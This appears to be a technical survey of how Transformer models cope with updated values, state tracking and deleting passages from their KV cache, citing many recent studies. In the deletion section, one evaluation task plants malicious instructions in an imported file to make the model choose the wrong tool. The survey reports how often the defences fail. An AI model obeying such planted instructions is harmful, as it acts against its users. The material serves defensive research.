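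Newer models still often fail when each update depends on the ones before it. On logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol found the current item in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Here the model must compute the current state from the log, a separate difficulty that the next section examines.

### How many weak competitors can outweigh one strong entry

A calculation for a single attention head shows how old entries could crowd out a new one. Suppose the cache holds one current entry and $n$ old ones, and each old entry scores $\Delta$ below the current one. If nothing else gets any attention, the softmax gives the current entry a share of

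$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

To reach 90 percent, $n\,e^{-\Delta}$ must come down to $1/9$, which means a gap of $\Delta=\ln(9n)$.

| Values for the label | Old entries | Share of the latest at a gap of 3 | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 91% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 69% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 17% | 6.8 |
| 400 | 399 | 5% | 8.2 |

With 399 old entries and a gap of 3, the latest value gets only about 5 percent of the attention, although each old entry gets far less. Each tenfold increase in old entries adds 2.3 to the gap required to keep the latest value's share constant. Guo and colleagues prove a general version in which the old scores may differ within a fixed range. If the gap stays the same while updates accumulate, the latest value's share tends to zero.

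The newest entry isn't guaranteed the highest score either. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the token's position. For entries with the same content, the score is then a sum of waves that rises and falls with distance. Guo and colleagues give an example with one wave that repeats every 10 tokens. An entry 1 token back outweighs one 5 tokens back by about 6 to 1. If both are 5 tokens further back, the older one outweighs the newer by the same ratio. A trained model combines many waves and can learn to favour recent entries, but the position signal alone doesn't ensure that it will.

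The table illustrates an effect that has not been proven to cause wrong answers. At a gap of 3, the latest value has about 20 times the weight of any single old value ($e^3\approx 20$), so a model that copied the value with the most attention would answer correctly even with 399 old values. An error requires either an old entry that scores higher than the current one or a mixture of old values that leads later layers to the wrong answer. A real model also has many heads and layers, and they don't all behave like the one illustrated here.

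Measurements inside models support part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state just before it answered. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 percent, compared with at most 6 percent in a control with shuffled values. The current value had reached the end of the network, but the model didn't use it.

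They then took prompts Qwen got wrong and replaced the key vectors of the old entries with those from matching prompts it got right. This closed about half the gap between the scores of the two answers. Replacing the current entry's key made matters worse. Attention to old values was 19 percentage points higher in Qwen's failures than in its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear difference, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

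### Whether the architecture is to blame

Wang and Sun suggest that weak resistance to interference is inherent in Transformers. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to standard attention's inability to selectively suppress outdated entries. Testing this claim would require comparing Transformers with models whose memory can be overwritten. Wang and Sun included no model known to have such a memory, and Chattaraj and Raj state that they tested only Transformers.

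In *Kernelized Linear Attention*, Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained small models that differed mainly in how their memory worked. Each label received two values, and the model had to return the later one. Training used up to 32 labels, and the tests used 64 to 384.

| Memory | 64 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention without position signals | 51% | 49% |
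| Softmax attention with rotary positions | 99.8% | 16% |
| Gated DeltaNet: fixed-size, can overwrite | 99.8% | 22% |
| KATA-M1: fixed-size, only adds | 52% | 48% |
| DeltaKATA-M1: same size as KATA-M1, can overwrite | 100% | 99.8% |

The last two rows show most clearly that the ability to overwrite helps a fixed-size memory. KATA-M1 adds both values at the same place in its memory and does little better than a coin toss. DeltaKATA-M1 has the same memory but uses the delta rule, which subtracts what the memory currently returns for a key before writing the new value, and it is almost always right.

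The comparison with write-once attention is less clear. With rotary positions, the attention model learned to return the later value almost perfectly at 64 labels, so a model can do this without erasing the old value. It failed at 384 labels, but it also failed on much longer texts when each label had only one value, which suggests the problem was length rather than old values. Gated DeltaNet, which could overwrite, did only slightly better. The test also used only two values per label, fewer than the smallest number in Wang and Sun's test.

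Two studies tested recall in larger models with a fixed-size memory, but both used each label only once, so they don't show whether old values would have crowded out new ones. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters recalled less as the number of facts grew. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) tested Mamba models with up to 7 billion parameters on lists of facts about people.

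A fairer comparison would run the full test on a large hybrid model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, and on a Transformer with similar size and training. Without it, we know that many Transformers show interference, but not whether other architectures show less.

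## Tracking a state that changes many times

In a log of blood pressures, the answer is always one of the written values, and the model only has to pick the latest. A log of moves is harder. "Swap the contents of Box R and Box S" names no object, so what Box R holds afterwards depends on everything that happened before. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines this task, *state tracking*, as applying actions $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ in order to a starting state $x$:

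$$x_n=(\delta_n\circ\dots\circ\delta_1)(x)$$

Chess games fit this form, and so do programs that reassign their variables.

### Three boxes by hand

Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and someone makes four swaps.

| Event | Box R | Box S | Box T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rabbit | sock | toy |
| 1. Swap R and S | sock | rabbit | toy |
| 2. Swap S and T | sock | toy | rabbit |
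| 3. Swap R and S | toy | sock | rabbit |
| 4. Swap S and T | toy | rabbit | sock |

Each object appears in the log only once, in the opening description, and all three locations given there are wrong by the end. The latest mention of Box R isn't enough to determine what it holds, because event 3 shows only that its contents came from Box S. The order of events also matters, since reversing events 2 and 3 would make the same four swaps return every object to its starting box.

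For a question about one box, we can work backwards. The toy moved to Box R from Box S in event 3, and to Box S from Box T, where it started, in event 2. This takes less bookkeeping than the full table, but each step still depends on the one before, because we don't know that event 2 matters until we have used event 3 to trace the toy to Box S.

An ordinary program would keep one record per box and overwrite it at each swap. A Transformer can't overwrite its cache. It can either compute the new state while reading each event and store it in that event's entries, or combine the events only when it reaches the question.

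### How a model links a box to its contents

Even without swaps, a model has to track which object belongs to which box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models do this with *binding IDs*, which are signals shared by the vectors of a box and its object. If Box R and the rabbit both carry ID 0, the model can answer a question about Box R by finding the object with ID 0.

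Part of that signal is the pair's place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that position works well only near the beginning and end of a long list. With 20 groups of linked items, position explained only about 20 percent of one small model's behaviour for groups in the middle, where the signal blurred into neighbouring positions. The models compensated with two other signals, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly at the answer.

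Oh and Demberg then asked what a swap does to these links. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, copied its internal activations at a chosen token from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. If the model updated its record of every box right after the swap, the activations at the end of the swap sentence should carry all the new contents. Copying those activations had only a weak effect, and only when the question was about the box that the swap sentence concerned. Copying the activations just before the answer had a much stronger effect for all three boxes.

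The model therefore seems to keep the original links and redirect the lookup. After two boxes swap contents, the model answers a question about either one by looking up the other's ID. For any other box, it still looks up that box's own ID.

After event 1 in the example, the model redirects a question about Box R (ID 0) to ID 1 and fetches the sock from the opening description. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to get 89 percent of these questions right, while random sets of the same size got 34 percent. The main tests used a single swap. With four, a model working this way would have to follow several redirections in a row before fetching anything.

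Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied longer logs, in which objects enter, leave and move between seven boxes. They trained small classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token before the answer. The classifiers correctly identified whether an object was in the queried box almost 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified where objects were across all the boxes less than 30 percent of the time, against 12 percent for guessing. If the model replayed the events layer by layer, earlier states of the queried box would appear in earlier layers, but they did not. The model seems to gather the relevant statements in parallel once it has processed the question.

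This shortcut causes errors that a running record would avoid. When an object is removed, CodeLlama tags it as removed regardless of which box it was in. Tang and colleagues told the model to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3, which should change nothing. CodeLlama omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49 percent. When an object was removed and later put back, CodeLlama still omitted it 62 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 70B did so only 1 percent of the time.

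### The record that a swap leaves in the cache

A model may store information that it doesn't use. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) had unmodified models read a description of the boxes and one swap. They then masked the description, leaving only the cache entries of the swap sentence visible, and asked what a box now held. The swap sentence names no object, and three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered at most about 6 percent of the questions correctly.

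Next they trained a small add-on that changed only how a model reads the cache while answering, which raised accuracy to between 75 and 100 percent. The unmodified model had written every cache entry, so the information must already have been in the cache. Training the same add-on with the description visible gave at most 25 percent accuracy, presumably because the model could keep reading the description instead.

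The unmodified model does use the record, mainly to determine where to attend. In one test, the prompt assigned 14, 18, 20 and 11 to the variables a, b, c and d, then set a to b + 1, so a became 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for that last line with entries from a prompt that set a to c + 1. The model then answered 21 in 64 percent of cases, although the prompt text hadn't changed. The effect vanished when they masked the line assigning c.

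So the cache holds more than a copy of the text, and an operation's entries can include values from earlier lines. But these values don't yet provide a usable running state. The experiments covered only single operations, and the add-on may do part of the calculation itself. The add-on also failed on numbers outside its training range, and it made the model up to 17 percentage points less accurate on programs that were fully visible.

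### How many steps fit into one pass

A Transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, but it runs its layers one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 sequential rounds of work in a forward pass, however many swaps the text describes.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) show how successive steps use up layers. They trained a 12-layer model on short programs with chains such as w = j, j = k, k = 2, and asked it for the value of w. The model learned to follow chains of up to four assignments with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. The value moved along the chain mostly in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the answer.

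A model can save rounds by combining events in pairs. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so it can merge events 1 and 2 while it merges events 3 and 4, then merge the two results. Each round halves the number of pieces, so $n$ events take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is 10 for a thousand events and 20 for a million. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a Transformer whose depth grows at this rate can handle such tasks. But a trained model's depth is fixed, so this method fails beyond some number of events.

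Some states allow a method whose number of rounds doesn't grow at all. The position of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a model can count flips in parallel. Swaps among three or four boxes also break down into a fixed number of such counts, even though order matters. With five boxes no such breakdown exists. (In algebra, the rearrangements of five objects form a *non-solvable* group.)

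In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized the idea of bounded rounds by proving that everything a Transformer can compute in one pass lies in *TC⁰*, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits of reasonable size. The gates in these circuits can check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1, however many inputs there are. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) apply this result to tracking objects through a series of swaps. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in *NC¹*, a class whose circuits can grow in depth in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no Transformer of fixed depth can track five objects correctly through swap sequences of every length.

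Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the numbers inside the model are precise to at most about $\log n$ bits, which ordinary 16-bit arithmetic satisfies on long inputs. It covers only a model that answers without reading its own earlier output.

The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. A million swaps would need 20 rounds, and an 80-layer model has four layers for each round. The bound alone therefore doesn't rule out success at any length used in practice, though training may not find a method that works.

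Models that answer directly fail far sooner than the theorem requires. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked models for the result of a short series of rearrangements of five items, without any written steps. A model with 0.8 billion parameters got 296 of 299 right after one event and 2 of 299 after two. A model with 27 billion got 3 of 100 right after two events, and usually repeated the latest event as if it were the new state. The theorem's limit applies to arbitrarily long inputs and can't explain a failure at two events, so these models evidently hadn't learned to combine events without writing out steps.

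Training on the task itself gives only limited help. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, trained small Transformers on logs of 8 to 256 updates that included swaps, and the models didn't fully master even the lengths they were trained on. One possible reason, given in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), is that Transformers appear to learn a largely separate solution for each length instead of one rule they can repeat. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, put the rearrangements into program traces with printed states. Transformers still failed, but some recurrent models (covered in a later section) succeeded.

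### Writing the state down

The common remedy is to have the model write out the state as it goes, as in the table of boxes above. After event 2 it writes "R sock, S toy, T rabbit", and those tokens enter the cache like any others. For event 3 it needs only that line and the event itself, so each step is a short lookup and a small change, however long the log is. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models that predict how programs run by writing out the program's full state after every step.

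Writing also gets around the limit on rounds. Within a pass, a high layer's results cannot reach a lower layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that written reasoning gets them there by turning the top layer's result into a token, which enters the network again at the bottom. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 states in turn can do at least 80,000 rounds of work in sequence. According to Lee, a later proof by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough to track any state with a finite number of possibilities, including five boxes.

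In Lee's tests, written steps raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score at two events from 3 to 96 correct answers out of 100, and the model made no mistakes at 8, 16 or 32 events. At 64 events it got the final state right in 24 of 25 runs. The model did less well on longer runs, getting every state right in 6 of 8 runs at 128 events and in 1 of 4 at 256.

The cache is still write-once. A model that writes 256 states leaves 255 outdated ones in it, all in the same format, so its own notes can cause the interference described in the last section.

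### What the written steps cost

Lee's 27-billion-parameter model wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per event at the lengths where it was reliable. Stronger models need fewer. Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, and counted the reasoning tokens. A provider may hide these tokens from the user, but the model still has to generate and read them.

| Model | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
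|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 |

Both models placed everyone correctly in all five of the longest documents. Sonnet typically took 136 seconds and cost 33 cents to produce an answer of five room assignments. Its 27,661 tokens would occupy about 9 GB in a cache like that of Llama 3 70B. Only one other model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all five documents right. Three models placed fewer people correctly on average than they would have by assuming that nobody had moved. Five documents are too few to rank the models finely, but they are enough to separate models that can sustain the procedure from those that can't.

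How demanding a task is depends on the kind of update it involves. Petty and colleagues distinguished four kinds in their benchmark, StateBench, and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on them.

| Update | Example | Result on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x = 4 | Strong |
| Replace a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| Change a value relative to itself | x = x + 5 | Down to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
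| Exchange values | x and y trade values | Down to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

A log of blood pressures belongs in the second row, so a model can do well on it and still fail to keep track of an inventory.

Some low scores on such tests may come from a cap on output length. When Lee ran part of StateBench with a cap of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 got 17 of 30 problems of the third kind right, and its other 13 replies all hit the cap. But GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 exchange problems, although only 4 of its replies hit the cap. With a cap four times as high and more reasoning effort, it solved one.

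### Leaving the calculation to a program

A cheaper arrangement uses the model only to read the events. Lee split each room-swap document into pieces of 50 lines, had the model list who swapped with whom, and let an ordinary program apply the swaps in order. All seven models tested both ways at 1,000 swaps solved all five documents with this method, including models that had solved none by reasoning. Sonnet's time fell from 136 to 10 seconds, partly because it read the pieces in parallel, and its cost fell by 55 percent.

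When text is this regular, a simple pattern-matching script can replace the model. One such script solved every document in under a millisecond. Models with a code tool can write such a program themselves, and GPT-6 Sol solved 27 of the 30 StateBench exchange problems that way.

The split works less well when the text doesn't state changes clearly. On comments from software issue trackers, a specially trained reader identified the new value of a field 69 percent of the time, only 8 percentage points better than guessing from how common each value was. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95 percent without the external record and 86 percent with it.

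### How one mistake spreads

An error in a replaced value lasts only until the next replacement. If a model misreads a blood pressure of 120 as 130, the next reading corrects the record. A later swap doesn't correct an earlier error, because the same swap applied to two different states always gives two different states. If a model misreads event 1 in the example as a swap of R and T but handles the other three events correctly, all three boxes are wrong after every event.

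Long logs therefore need extremely reliable steps. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps are right with probability $p^n$. At 99.9 percent per step, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being error-free. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the model must make at most about one error per 9,500 steps.

Moving the calculation into a program prevents calculation errors, but the model can still misread the input. In Lee's room-swap test, one small model misread 1 of 4,950 swaps and another misread 2 of 5,000, and each misreading made the answer for a whole document wrong. In a much longer run, a model misread event 278 of 43,687, and the record was wrong at all 43,410 positions from that event on.

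Leaving out doubtful events makes the results worse, since skipping a swap is also a mistake. In one of Lee's early trials, it cut the share of correct final states from 80 percent to at most 1.5 percent. A safer program keeps every state that a doubtful event might have led to until a later observation, such as a look inside one of the boxes, rules some out. In a replay of 24 misreadings, the true state always stayed among the candidates, and the program never labelled a wrong state as certain. But without such observations, it could not determine a single certain state at 74 percent or more of the positions in long logs.

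## Deleting something the model has already read

An error in the input is often discovered only after the model has read past it. A retrieved document may turn out to be out of date, a tool may have returned a wrong result, or a nurse may withdraw a blood pressure reading because the cuff was loose. By then the cache holds keys and values for the bad passage and for everything after it. A program can easily remove the passage's own entries because it has their positions recorded, but the remaining cache still differs from that of a model that never read the passage.

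### How a deleted passage survives

A deletion splits the text into a prefix, the span to delete and a suffix. The prefix entries stay correct because the causal mask kept the span from affecting them. The suffix entries are no longer correct from the second layer up, because the model computed those keys and values from vectors that already contained information from the span.

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) showed that a model can answer from these traces alone. In one of their histories, an event sets register S to online, and a later event reads only "M mirrors S". They left out the first event's cache entries and asked Qwen3-8B for the state of M. The model answered "online". When the omitted event had set S to offline, it answered "offline", although the visible text was the same. In all 99 pairs where the answer differed between the two versions, it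 matched the omitted value.

How much deleted information a model can recover depends on the kind of information and on the wording of the later event. On-or-off states could be recovered well above chance, but three-digit numbers could not be recovered at all. When the later event said that a flag "was made consistent with" a check result, Qwen3-8B recovered the result 94 percent of the time. With "was written from", it did so 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet for all sixteen wordings tested, a simple classifier could read the state from the later event's stored values at least 99 percent of the time. The deleted information can therefore still be in the cache even when the model's answers don't reflect it.

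The traces can also include conclusions. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule that allows cancelling an order only while its status is pending, then changed the status to shipped. Replacing only the cache entries of the status field did not change the decision, but recomputing all the entries that follow the field changed it completely. The models had worked out the decision while reading and stored it in later entries, largely at punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the eight most influential of these entries moved the decision 74 to 79 percent of the way, while replacing eight random ones moved it by at most 3.5 percent. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, it referred back to the field, and replacing only the field's entries was enough to change the decision.

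These traces are sometimes useful. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarize each block of their reasoning and then mask the block. Recomputing the summaries' entries without the blocks lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the summary text stayed the same.

*Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* points out that dropping entries to save memory (covered in the next section) leaves the later entries valid because the text hasn't changed.

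### Five methods and their cost

Suppose a context has 32,000 tokens, and we want to delete the 200 tokens that follow the first 1,000. The suffix after the deleted tokens has 30,800 tokens.

| Method | Entries of the span | Entries of the suffix | Tokens to process again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore the span | Visible | Unchanged | None, apart from the instruction |
| Masking | Hidden but still stored | Unchanged | None |
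| Removing rows and shifting positions | Gone | Moved up, content unchanged | None |
| Recomputing the suffix | Gone | Rebuilt | 30,800 |
| Learned replacement entries | Replaced | Unchanged | 200 |

Only recomputation gives the same cache as a text that never contained the span. Its cost depends on how much text follows the span, not on the span's length. If the model processes $L$ tokens after a cached prefix of $P$ tokens, each attention head in each layer makes this many comparisons between queries and keys:

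$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(P+i)=LP+\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

With $P=1{,}000$ and $L=30{,}800$, that comes to 505 million comparisons. Reading the edited text from scratch would take only half a million more, so keeping the prefix saves 0.1 percent. Processing only the 200 tokens of the span takes 220,000 comparisons, about 2,300 times fewer. If the span came later, with only 800 tokens after it, recomputing those tokens would take 25 million comparisons. Text that may need correcting is therefore better placed near the end of the context.

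Li and colleagues, who developed the learned method, KVEraser, compared it with the others on three tasks:

- **Two numbers.** A long text gives two different numbers for the same random label. After deletion of the earlier one, the model has to give only the later one.
- **Document questions.** A long document contains an inserted passage of 100 tokens that misleads the model. There were 822 questions.
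- **Tool choice.** An imported file contains malicious instructions to pick the wrong tool. There were 100 cases.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The first column is for Llama 3.1 8B at 32,000 tokens, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Two numbers | Document questions | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore the span | 51% | 24% | 62% |
| Removing rows and shifting positions | 3% | 60% | 28% |
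| Recomputing the first 15% of the suffix | 29% | 80% | 42% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 89% | 86% |

Recomputing the whole suffix matched KVEraser on the two numbers and beat it on the other tasks.

### Telling the model to ignore it

The instruction in these tests specified what to disregard by quoting the passage or naming the file. The model still failed on three quarters of the document questions. In the two-number test, Qwen3-8B gave both numbers more often as the text grew longer.

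For replacing a value, a correction that states the new value works better than a request to forget the old one. Li appended one line giving the order's new status and stating that this status overrode earlier values and conclusions. The model then chose the right action as reliably as when the prompt had the status at the end. When told instead to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, the model was less reliable, with an average probability of 81 percent for the right action. However, the old value stays in the cache after a correction, so a long series of corrections builds up the same kind of history that caused interference in the tests of repeated updates.

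### Masking can hide too much

Masking gives the unwanted entries zero attention weight, as the causal mask does for later positions. It takes very little time, but the entries stay in memory.

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what else a mask removes. In one example, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and an update changes it to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. The correct answer is now "18 hours". The first record's number is outdated, but that record is the only place where the unit appears.

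They asked eight models 60 questions of this kind. When they masked the whole first record, every model preferred the new value to the old one more strongly, and the odds rose more than a thousandfold on average. Yet six of the eight gave fewer complete answers, which required the right number, the right unit and a proper ending. These six lost 198 answers between them:

- In 95 cases, the unit was missing, vague or wrong.
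- In 103 cases, two Gemma models gave the correct answer and then kept writing until they reached the limit of 256 tokens. They typically reread the question and remarked that something it referred to was missing.

When Zhou and colleagues masked only the old number and left the unit visible, all eight models answered all 60 questions completely.

Comparing only the scores of the old and new answers would have hidden this damage. In seven of the eight models, masking the record made the correct answer less probable. Its score rose relative to the old answer's only because the old answer's probability fell even more.

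Longer texts show the same problem. On questions about the revision history of Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.8-27B gave complete answers 68 percent of the time with everything visible. Masking all versions except the last reduced that share to 14 percent, while masking only the passages that had changed left it at 66 percent. Most of these questions concerned past versions or the changes between them, so hiding whole versions was bound to lower the score.

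Choosing what to mask is difficult to automate. Zhou and colleagues had models detect outdated records in natural text and compared the resulting masks with random masks that hid records equally often. In 14 comparisons, the detectors showed no clear advantage. Detection also adds about 0.6 seconds to each update. The masked models often wrote longer answers, which can cancel out the time saved by not recomputing.

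### What recomputation removes from the past

Zhou and colleagues also tested updates that affect a chain of facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An invented update then makes Stanton the creator, so the creator's employer is now Pixar. The answer to a question about the earlier records should still be "Dark Horse Comics".

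They built 600 such histories and compared three ways to handle the outdated records: leaving them in place, masking them, or deleting them and recomputing the rest.

| Model | Question about | Left in place | Masked | Deleted and recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Current facts | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| | Past facts | 88% | 74% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Current facts | 44% | 64% | 71% |
| | Past facts | 86% | 80% | 60% |
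| Qwen3-32B | Current facts | 82% | 83% | 93% |
| | Past facts | 97% | 82% | 41% |

Compared with masking, recomputation raised accuracy on current facts by 4 to 10 percentage points and lowered it on past facts by 20 to 41. In 520 of the 600 histories, the old answer was still in the text. For instance, "Dark Horse Comics" remained, but nothing connected it to Abe Sapien any more.

Recomputing changes both the content of the later entries and their positions. To find out which mattered, Zhou and colleagues changed one at a time. Rebuilding the entries in their original positions, with the old records hidden, lowered scores on past facts by 20 to 41 points. Removing the masked rows and moving the old entries up changed the result by about 1 point at most. So the contaminated entries had helped the models answer questions about the past. In both Qwen models, they had also interfered with current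 answers.

Whether the model should lose past facts depends on why they were deleted. If a hospital must erase a reading, the model should no longer be able to report it, but a doctor may still need to ask about a reading that has only been superseded. One solution is to keep two caches, the original for questions about the past and a recomputed one for everything else. This was 4.5 to 6.6 points more accurate than the best single method, but it needs twice the storage and a way to tell which kind of question the user is asking. If the cache must be recomputed anyway, editing the text is probably simpler than deleting from it. The duration record could state "18 hours, previously 12 hours", which keeps the unit and labels the old value.

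On histories of about 39,000 to 80,000 tokens, recomputation gave the best answers about current facts. Qwen3.8-27B gave complete answers to 95 percent of the questions with recomputation, 90 percent with the old records visible and 80 percent with them masked. Gemma 4 26B did so for 71 percent with recomputation, 30 percent with the records visible and 50 percent with them masked. Masking also didn't stop the models from quoting outdated records. Qwen quoted them in 148 of 373 answers, down from 297 without a mask. This may be partly because Qwen3.8 is a hybrid model. A mask hides entries in its full-attention layers but can't remove a record from the fixed-size state of its other layers.

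### Recomputing only part of the suffix

A program can rebuild some of the suffix entries and reuse the rest. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, choose which entries to rebuild by their relevance to the next question. Their method removes the span, corrects the positions, scores each remaining token by comparing it with the words of the question, and recomputes the highest-scoring sentences or paragraphs. In the 32,000-token example, a budget of 2 percent means recomputing 616 tokens instead of 30,800.

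With that budget, five models got 90 to 100 percent right on the two-number test. Yu and colleagues found it essential to recompute whole passages. When they used the same budget to recompute the highest-scoring individual tokens instead, accuracy fell by more than 80 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On ordinary questions that combine facts from several passages, a budget of 5 percent performed nearly as well as full recomputation.

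Another option is to recompute the text just after the change. *PatchKV* (2026) reports that the stored values change most near an edit and generally less with distance. Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, found that recomputing a window next to the edit recovered at least 94 percent of the margin in favour of the right answer and was 13 to 21 times faster than rereading the full text. The advantage largely disappeared when the text containing the answer was further from the edit. That may explain why recomputing the first 15 percent of the suffix did so badly on the two-number test, where the remaining number could be anywhere after the deleted one.

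Both approaches are approximate because the entries the program doesn't rebuild stay contaminated. When it rebuilds scattered passages, these can also draw on contaminated entries before them. If the program chooses passages by the question, a cache that serves many questions may need repeated repairs, because the next question may depend on different passages.

### KVEraser: replacing the span with trained entries

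KVEraser leaves the suffix contaminated and replaces the deleted span's keys and values with new ones meant to cancel the effect. The number of entries stays the same, so no positions change. Suppose a component of the attention output would be 125 with a clean cache but is 122 with the contaminated suffix. The new entries then need to contribute the missing 3. This is only the intuition, because attention weights are shared among all entries and changing one entry affects the others.

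The model produces the new entries by reading the span again with the prefix cache available and a small add-on switched on. The add-on has about 0.6 percent as many parameters as the model and stays off at all other times. The add-on doesn't use the suffix or the question, so the compute needed doesn't depend on the suffix's length, and one edit can be reused for all later questions.

For training, Li and colleagues first had the unmodified model answer from a text without the span. They then trained the add-on so that the model would give the same answer $a_1,\dots,a_N$ from the edited cache, by minimizing

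$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p\,(a_t\mid \text{edited cache},\,u,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where $u$ is the question. The training had two stages. The first used 80,000 Wikipedia texts with an inserted passage from another article. The model had to find the words just before or after a given phrase, which was sometimes next to the insertion and sometimes elsewhere. The add-on therefore had to suppress the insertion without damaging access to the rest. The second stage used about 11,500 examples of the three tasks in the comparison. The document and tool tests then used datasets that had played no part in training.

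In the two-number test, Qwen3-8B with KVEraser was almost perfect at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, with 100 texts at each length. Over that range, the time KVEraser took to edit the cache and answer rose by 29.6 percent, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold. With Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 80 percent and 32-fold. Full recomputation took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on tool choice.

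KVEraser's errors show that deleted text can still affect the model's output. In nearly half of its 94 wrong answers to document questions, the model relied on the misleading passage. In all 14 of its wrong tool choices, it picked the tool the malicious file specified. A failure rate of 14 percent is too high for a defence against attacks, especially since the test involved only two kinds of malicious instruction.

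The method also requires someone to find the span first, and each model needs its own trained add-on. Li and colleagues tested only two models with 8 billion parameters, on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and deleted only one continuous span at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly on spans longer than those in training, from 80 percent at 100 tokens to 78 percent at 1,000. The suffix entries still carry information from the span, so KVEraser can't guarantee that private data is gone.

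### Encoding blocks separately so that deletion is exact

Each entry can depend on all the text before it, so a deleted document can still affect the entries after it. If the model processes each document separately, deleting one leaves the others' entries correct.

*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) introduced such a scheme to avoid reprocessing the same retrieved passages for every request. According to *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026), the model encodes each block separately, except the last. The program assigns each token its position in the full text and joins the stored entries, so the last block, usually the question, can attend to all of them. Models need further training to work this way. *SIFT* (2026) notes that just joining separately computed caches significantly reduces accuracy, because no document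 has attended to any other.

A program can remove one of the separate blocks without changing the others, but it must recompute the last block, which has attended to all of them. In a long conversation, the last block would soon contain most of the text.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, solve this with an architecture called SMem. An encoder turns each block of 64 tokens into memory rows without seeing any other block. A second part, the reader, predicts the next token by attending to earlier tokens in its own block and looking up the memory rows of earlier blocks, which it never changes. Deleting a block's rows therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded the block. This holds for any weights because it follows from the connections in the network. After a deletion, the program only has to run the reader again on the current block.

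Deleting a block and producing the next output was 8.5 to 452 times faster than recomputing the suffix in a comparable Transformer. The texts timed were at least 32 times longer than those used in training, so these results don't show that the answers would be good.

Separate encoding has several costs:

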